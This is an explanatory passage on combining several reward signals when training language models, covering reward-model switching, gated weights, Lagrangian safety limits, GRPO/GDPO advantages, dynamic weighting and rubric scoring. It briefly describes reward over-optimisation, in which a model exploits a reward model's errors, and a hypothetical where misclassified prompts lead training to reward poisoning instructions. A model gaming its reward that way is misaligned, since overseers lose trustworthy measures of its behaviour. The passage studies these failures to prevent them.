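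An early approach was to switch between reward models. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Training used the safety score if the developers had tagged the prompt as likely to draw unsafe answers, or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. Each reward model therefore had a weight of either 0 or 1. Training ignored the helpfulness score on tagged prompts, even innocent ones, although a tenth of the safety model's training data came from helpfulness comparisons.

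### A gate over nineteen scores

A gate can make the same decision gradually. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM on top of Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It predicts 19 ratings for an answer, such as correctness, honesty, safety and code style. A small network then reads the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to one:

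R(x, y) = g₁(x)r₁(x, y) + g₂(x)r₂(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x)r₁₉(x, y)

Here x is the prompt and y the answer. Wang and colleagues want safety to have a large weight for prompts that easily trigger unsafe answers and a small one for maths problems. The gate learns to set these weights from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, rather than from hand-written rules. The part of the model that produces the 19 ratings stays frozen during this training.

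Most of the ratings rose with the length of the answer, so any non-negative weighting would have favoured long answers. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each rating before applying the gate. They chose a multiple large enough to remove the correlation on a reference dataset.

They tested ArmoRM on RewardBench, where a grader has to pick the better of two answers.

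| Grader | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM with gate, 8 billion parameters | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| Ordinary reward model on the same base | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 84.2 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Reward model with 340 billion parameters | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |

The gain over the ordinary reward model is large, but it can't be credited to the gate alone. ArmoRM also used detailed ratings from eight datasets, the correction for length, and new preference data that included 80,000 pairs from a maths dataset. The published results don't include a comparison that would isolate the gate by combining the same 19 ratings with the best constant weights. RewardBench tests how well a grader judges finished answers, not how good a language model becomes when trained with that grader.

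The gate takes only the prompt as input, so all answers to one prompt are compared with the same weights, but the weights vary between prompts. This variation makes the model harder to inspect than a plain sum. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, can average ArmoRM's 19 ratings into a single direction inside the network, but according to its documentation, no single direction is right for all inputs.

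### Limits instead of weights

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses the Lagrange multipliers described in the previous section to limit how harmful a chatbot's answers are. Crowdworkers compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed reply is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Separating the questions raised agreement between workers from 62 per cent, when they gave a single overall preference, to 69 per cent on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety.

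From these labels the researchers trained a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C, which is above zero for harmful answers. Ideally every answer would have a cost of zero or less. That is hard to enforce, so they limit the average cost instead, and training maximises

average R − λ × (average C + d)

where λ is the multiplier and d sets how strict the limit is. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) divides the training signal by 1 + λ, which turns the multiplier into a pair of weights that add up to one: 1/(1 + λ) on helpfulness and λ/(1 + λ) on harmlessness. A multiplier of 4 therefore means weights of 0.2 and 0.8. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also handle images, gives the update as

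ln λ ← ln λ + αλ × (average C + d)

If α = 0.1, λ = 1 and the average cost is 2 units over the limit, λ rises to 1.22 and the weight on harmlessness rises from 0.50 to 0.55.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open model, in three rounds. Crowdworkers flagged 53.08 per cent of the original model's answers as harmful and 2.45 per cent of the final model's. Both crowdworkers and GPT-4 also rated the final model more helpful. From the second round on, the researchers also searched for prompts that drew harmful answers and added them to the training data, so these results don't isolate the multiplier's effect.

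One direct comparison used models trained with seven fixed penalties on cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, the extreme values improved one objective at the expense of the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 gave a reasonable balance but did worse than a multiplier that changed during training.

In theory, a constant weight should also work. When training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, each weighting has a single best policy, so a model trained throughout with the multiplier's final value should reach the same policy. The researchers didn't try that value, so their results don't rule this out. The multiplier's practical advantage is that it finds a suitable weight in one run, while a search by hand took seven.

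The multiplier doesn't solve the problem of the joke and the dangerous request, because at any moment it is the same for all prompts. The limit also applies only to the average cost, so nine very safe answers with a cost of −3 can offset one terrible answer with a cost of 20. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that tighten the limit, including one that guarantees it with high confidence and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method leaves the model frozen and applies the trade-off while the model generates an answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

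### Stopping before a score becomes misleading

Multipliers can also stop training from pushing a score too high. A reward model only approximates what people want. As its score rises, the answers improve at first, but beyond some point the language model exploits the reward model's mistakes and the answers get worse. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed finding that turning point, which they call a proxy point, and training the language model to reach it rather than to maximise the score.

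*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to apply the method with one reward model. The researchers first train several models only to maximise the score, and plot that score against the verdicts of a better "gold" grader. They use the most conservative turning point from these runs as the target score. In the real training run, the objective is to reach the target while staying close to the starting model. The multiplier on the score is high until the model meets the target and then drops, so the model is not rewarded for going further.

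With a fixed weight, a developer would have to guess how far each score will rise. Setting a target instead requires extra training runs and a gold grader for comparison. If a better grader is available and practical to use, training on it directly may be simpler.

### Choosing the weights after training

Users differ in what they want, so several methods leave the choice of weights until the model is in use. *Rewarded soups* (2023) starts by training one copy of a model on each reward. To serve a user who wants weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it averages the two copies' parameters, the numbers that define the network, in that proportion:

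θ = 0.7θ₁ + 0.3θ₂

Two training runs thus cover a whole range of trade-offs. Averaging parameters need not average behaviour, since a network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters. The method relies on the empirical finding that separately trained copies of the same starting model can be averaged and still work, which its inventors report held across their large-scale tasks.

Another approach is to train a single model that takes the weights as input, like the Minecart agents in the previous section. The simplest way is to write the weights into the prompt, but *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such control can be weak and sensitive to wording. In the Conditional Language Policy of 2024, Kaiwen Wang, Rahul Kidambi and colleagues instead feed the weights into the network's attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another.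 Other designs put the weights into small add-on modules, or use a router to select experts for the requested balance.

The weights used to generate an answer can differ from those the user sets. *MATO* (2026) combines the word probabilities that a model produces under different instructions, one for each objective. It starts with the user's weights and adjusts them as the model writes its answer, without changing the instructions.

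All of these methods let someone choose the weights. This suits tone or length better than safety, because a person who wants to know how to poison a neighbour would set the weight on helpfulness to 1.

### When different answers get the same score

Much recent training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, the graders' scores are added up, and each answer's total is compared with the others:

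advantage = (total − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that adding the rewards before computing advantages loses information. They instead compute an advantage for each reward separately, add the advantages, and rescale the result across the whole batch.

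Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem. One grader gives a point for a correct answer and another gives a point for a short one.

| Answer | Correct | Short | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before the final rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right but long | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B: wrong but short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| C: wrong but short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
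| D: wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GRPO reinforces the only correct answer exactly as much as each of two wrong ones. GDPO ranks the correct answer first, but it does so because correct answers were rare in this group, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation gives the rarer success more influence. If two answers had been right and long and one wrong and short, GDPO would have ranked the wrong one first.

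GDPO also can't separate the answers in a group when the two rewards are perfectly opposed. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, and write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. The advantages for each reward are non-zero (0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first, and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second), but with equal weights they sum to zero for every answer, as in GRPO.

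*BalCapRL* (2026), which presents a system for captioning images, proves that GRPO cannot distinguish between answers with equal weighted totals. This is true of any weighted sum, and the weights are meant to specify which combinations of rewards count as equally good. A designer who gives correctness and brevity equal weight treats a long correct answer and a short wrong one as equally good. If that seems wrong, the problem is in the weights or the rewards.

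### What separate normalisation achieved

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on calling software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Over five training runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and one with 3 billion averaged 40.9 and 39.2 per cent. With a popular simplification of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, the smaller model scored zero on format.

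They then trained three models on maths with rewards for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). GDPO broke the length limit less often than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and test. GDPO was more accurate in ten combinations and GRPO in four, with one tie.

Changing the weights had surprisingly little effect. With the weight on correctness fixed at 1, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. The model clearly wrote more long answers only when the weight was lowered to 0.25. Brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps while its accuracy dipped.

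Changing the length reward worked better. An answer now earned the point for brevity only if it was also correct, so a short wrong answer scored 0, a long correct one 1 and a short correct one 2. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME, a set of difficult math competition problems.

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
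| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

For GDPO, the new reward improved accuracy more than the switch from GRPO had. Under this reward, lowering the weight on length also had the expected gradual effect. The designer had found that the value of brevity depends on the situation, in this case on whether the answer is right, and built that condition into the reward module while keeping the weights constant.

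When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on programming with three rewards, the GDPO and GRPO versions passed almost the same share of tests, but the GDPO version wrote fewer overlong answers and fewer programs that crashed. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) later used GDPO to train models that search for information.

### Changing the weights during training

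*Focal Reward* (2026) distinguishes methods that adapt the weights to the prompt from those that adapt them to the state of training. The second kind treats all prompts alike but shifts weight between objectives as the model learns.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents two such methods. One keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is higher when the latest version of the model has found a new trade-off on the Pareto front. This changes the size of the reward but not the balance between objectives. It should have no effect in standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any common factor. The differences reported for GRPO, such as 85.0 per cent correct against 83.2 for fixed weights, may therefore be due to chance.

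The other method does change the balance. At each step it works out the gradient of every objective, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to improve it. It then updates the weights:

wᵢ ← wᵢ × exp(ηIᵢ/μ), rescaled to add up to one

Iᵢ is the overlap between objective i's gradient and the sum of all the gradients, and η and μ set how fast the weights change. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and improving it helps the others. An objective that conflicts with the rest can lose weight, which would be worrying if that objective were safety. Lu and colleagues intend the method for cases where nobody has specified priorities.

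They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems, using simple rules to score accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and compared the new method with three sets of fixed weights. The weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, while the weight on accuracy kept rising. With GRPO, the new method matched the best fixed weights on accuracy, at 83.6 per cent, and used 650 tokens per answer, while the fixed weights used at least 831.

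The fixed weights look much better in the experiment on the first method, which used different settings, including a constant learning rate. The entries below show accuracy, tokens per answer and clarity, averaged over the best trade-offs from each run. The fixed weights are 0.25 for accuracy and 0.375 each for conciseness and clarity. REINFORCE and RLOO are other training algorithms.

| Weights and settings | GRPO | REINFORCE | RLOO |
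|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, settings of the second experiment | 0.835 / 842 / 0.950 | 0.755 / 1361 / 0.825 | 0.830 / 824 / 0.940 |
| Gradient-based, same settings | 0.836 / 650 / 0.980 | 0.802 / 1202 / 0.868 | 0.820 / 701 / 0.980 |
| Fixed, settings of the first experiment | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 | 0.778 / 676 / 0.985 | 0.830 / 565 / 0.967 |

Constant weights with better settings did as well as dynamic weights under GRPO, and gave more accurate and shorter answers under RLOO. Lu and colleagues report that dynamic weights had better trade-offs on further datasets and models when all methods used the same learning rate, so they may well help when the settings are fixed. But the table suggests that a developer using constant weights might gain as much by tuning the rest of the training. For two other models, shorter answers were always less accurate, and the gains from dynamic weights were limited.

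Computing the gradients also slows training. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, found that this method made each training step 2.6 to 2.9 times as long. *SAW* instead sets the weights from the scores alone, in proportion to each reward's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean). They reason that a model has little left to learn from a reward on which all answers score alike. GDPO, by contrast, stretches a trivial difference between 0.99 and 1.00 as far as one between 0 and 1.

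For a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate p, the coefficient of variation is √((1 − p)/p). If a model gets the format right 90 per cent of the time and the answer right 10 per cent of the time, the coefficients are 0.33 and 3, which scale to weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The harder reward gets more weight regardless of its importance, though a developer can multiply the weights by constant priorities. The weights also depend on where each scale starts, because adding 3 to every score shrinks the coefficient without changing the differences between answers.

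He and colleagues tested the weightings on tool calling, with and without GDPO's separate normalisation. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent.

| Weights | 1.5 billion, GRPO | 1.5 billion, GDPO | 3 billion, GRPO | 3 billion, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 32.55 | 33.82 | 36.27 | 35.58 |
| From gradients | 33.41 | 33.93 | 35.60 | 36.43 |
| From the spread of scores | 33.53 | 34.02 | 36.35 | 36.62 |

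Their method scored highest in every comparison, but its lead over equal weights ranged from 0.08 to 1.04 points. On the larger model, plain GRPO with equal weights beat both gradient-based GRPO and equal-weight GDPO, which contradicts Liu and colleagues' result on an earlier version of the same benchmark. The figures average four evaluations of each model, which don't measure how much results vary between training runs. On summarising Reddit posts, the new weights raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO, and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The judge was the same language model that had supplied the rewards, so part of the gain could come from a closer fit to how that model scores summaries.

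Constant weights can be based on the same statistics. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) measures each reward's standard deviation once, on about 5 per cent of the training data. It divides each reward by its standard deviation and doubles the weight of the reward for covering the right topics.

### A separate checklist for each prompt

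Rubrics let the balance vary with the prompt without a gate. A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular prompt, each with its own weight, and a language model judges whether an answer meets them. A question about chest pain might have a criterion for advising the person to call an ambulance, while a request for a joke wouldn't. *RAR^2* (2026) gives the standard score:

score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

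Here cᵢ is the judge's score on criterion i, and a negative weight marks something to avoid. The division keeps scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

Within a prompt this is again a weighted sum, so an answer can make up for failing an important criterion by meeting others. Suppose the ambulance criterion has a weight of 5, explaining possible causes 3, a clear layout 2 and a kind tone 2. An answer that meets everything except the first scores 7/12, or 0.58, while one that only says to call an ambulance scores 0.42. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation, and describes grouping criteria so that an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) deals with criteria that depend on one another. For example, an answer that names the wrong drug shouldn't earn points for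 the right dose. The paper's method uses a graph of these dependencies to adjust the scores before adding them.

A compromise is to fix the weights separately for each type of task. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to use tools safely, gives each dimension of its rubric a weight between 0 and 3. All harmless requests share one set of weights, and other types of request can have a different set. The developers picked the values by comparing training runs.

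How much each criterion in a rubric influences the total score depends on the judge as well as the official weights. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, score each criterion by the log ratio of the judge's probabilities for "yes" and "no". They measured the gap between the average scores of answers that actually met a criterion and answers that didn't. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gap averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria. A criterion's real influence is its weight times its gap, so two equally weighted criteria with gaps of 30 and 10 have effective weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

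The researchers tried to correct for this by using the true labels to give every criterion the same gap, but the share of answer groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent. Dividing a criterion's scores by a small gap also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion.

The paper's method caps extreme scores and leaves the weights unchanged. It sorts all scores for a prompt, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and replaces any score beyond the clusters' medians with the nearer median. For example, an answer with scores of 12, 12 and −10 averages 4.7 and ranks below one with scores of −10, −10 and 45, which averages 8.3 although it meets only one criterion. If the medians are −10 and 12, capping reduces the 45 to 12 and the second answer's average to −2.7, so the first answer ranks higher.

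Fan and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks, with three runs per method, weighting the rewards equally in every run. On WritingBench, where a separate critic model scores texts from 10 to 100, the model scored 43.3 before this training. Training on the raw sum raised the score to 45.8, and training on the capped sum instead raised it to 52.2. The 6.4-point gap between the two methods is far larger than the variation between runs.

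They also compared equal, official and learned weights for ranking answers. Official weights did better than equal ones in four of ten settings, worse in four and the same in two. Learned weights, produced by a small network from the judge's scores and the types of criteria, did better in nine. For the capped scores with a stronger judge, the figures were 81.0 per cent for equal, 81.4 for official and 82.9 for learned weights. But the test defined the better answer as the one that meets more criteria, with each counting once. Importance weights are unlikely to do well on a measure that treats all criteria as equally important, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would agree with them.

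### Unfamiliar prompts

Weights that depend on the prompt work only if the system classifies the prompt correctly. Suppose a gate has learned to give helpfulness a weight of 0.6 for jokes, and someone asks how to poison a person "for a comedy sketch". If the gate classifies this as a joke, the partial instructions from the first table score 0.60 and the refusal 0.46, so training rewards the instructions. With a constant weight of 0.45, the refusal would score higher, but jokes would be blander.

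The graders can also fail on new prompts. In Dai and colleagues' first round, the cost model correctly classified 95.6 per cent of test answers as safe or unsafe. In the second round, after the researchers had added prompts designed to break the language model, the new cost model classified 84.5 per cent correctly. If the multiplier is based on such scores, the limit can appear to be met when it isn't.

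Most of the tests stay close to the training data. Dai and colleagues used new prompts, but these came from the same safety categories, similar public datasets and the same searches for weak spots. Liu and colleagues trained on maths and tested on other maths, and He and colleagues trained and tested on the same collection of Reddit posts. None of these experiments included a direct test, which would train one model with prompt-dependent weights and another with carefully tuned constant ones, leave a whole kind of request, such as medical questions, out of training, and have people judge both models' answers to those requests.
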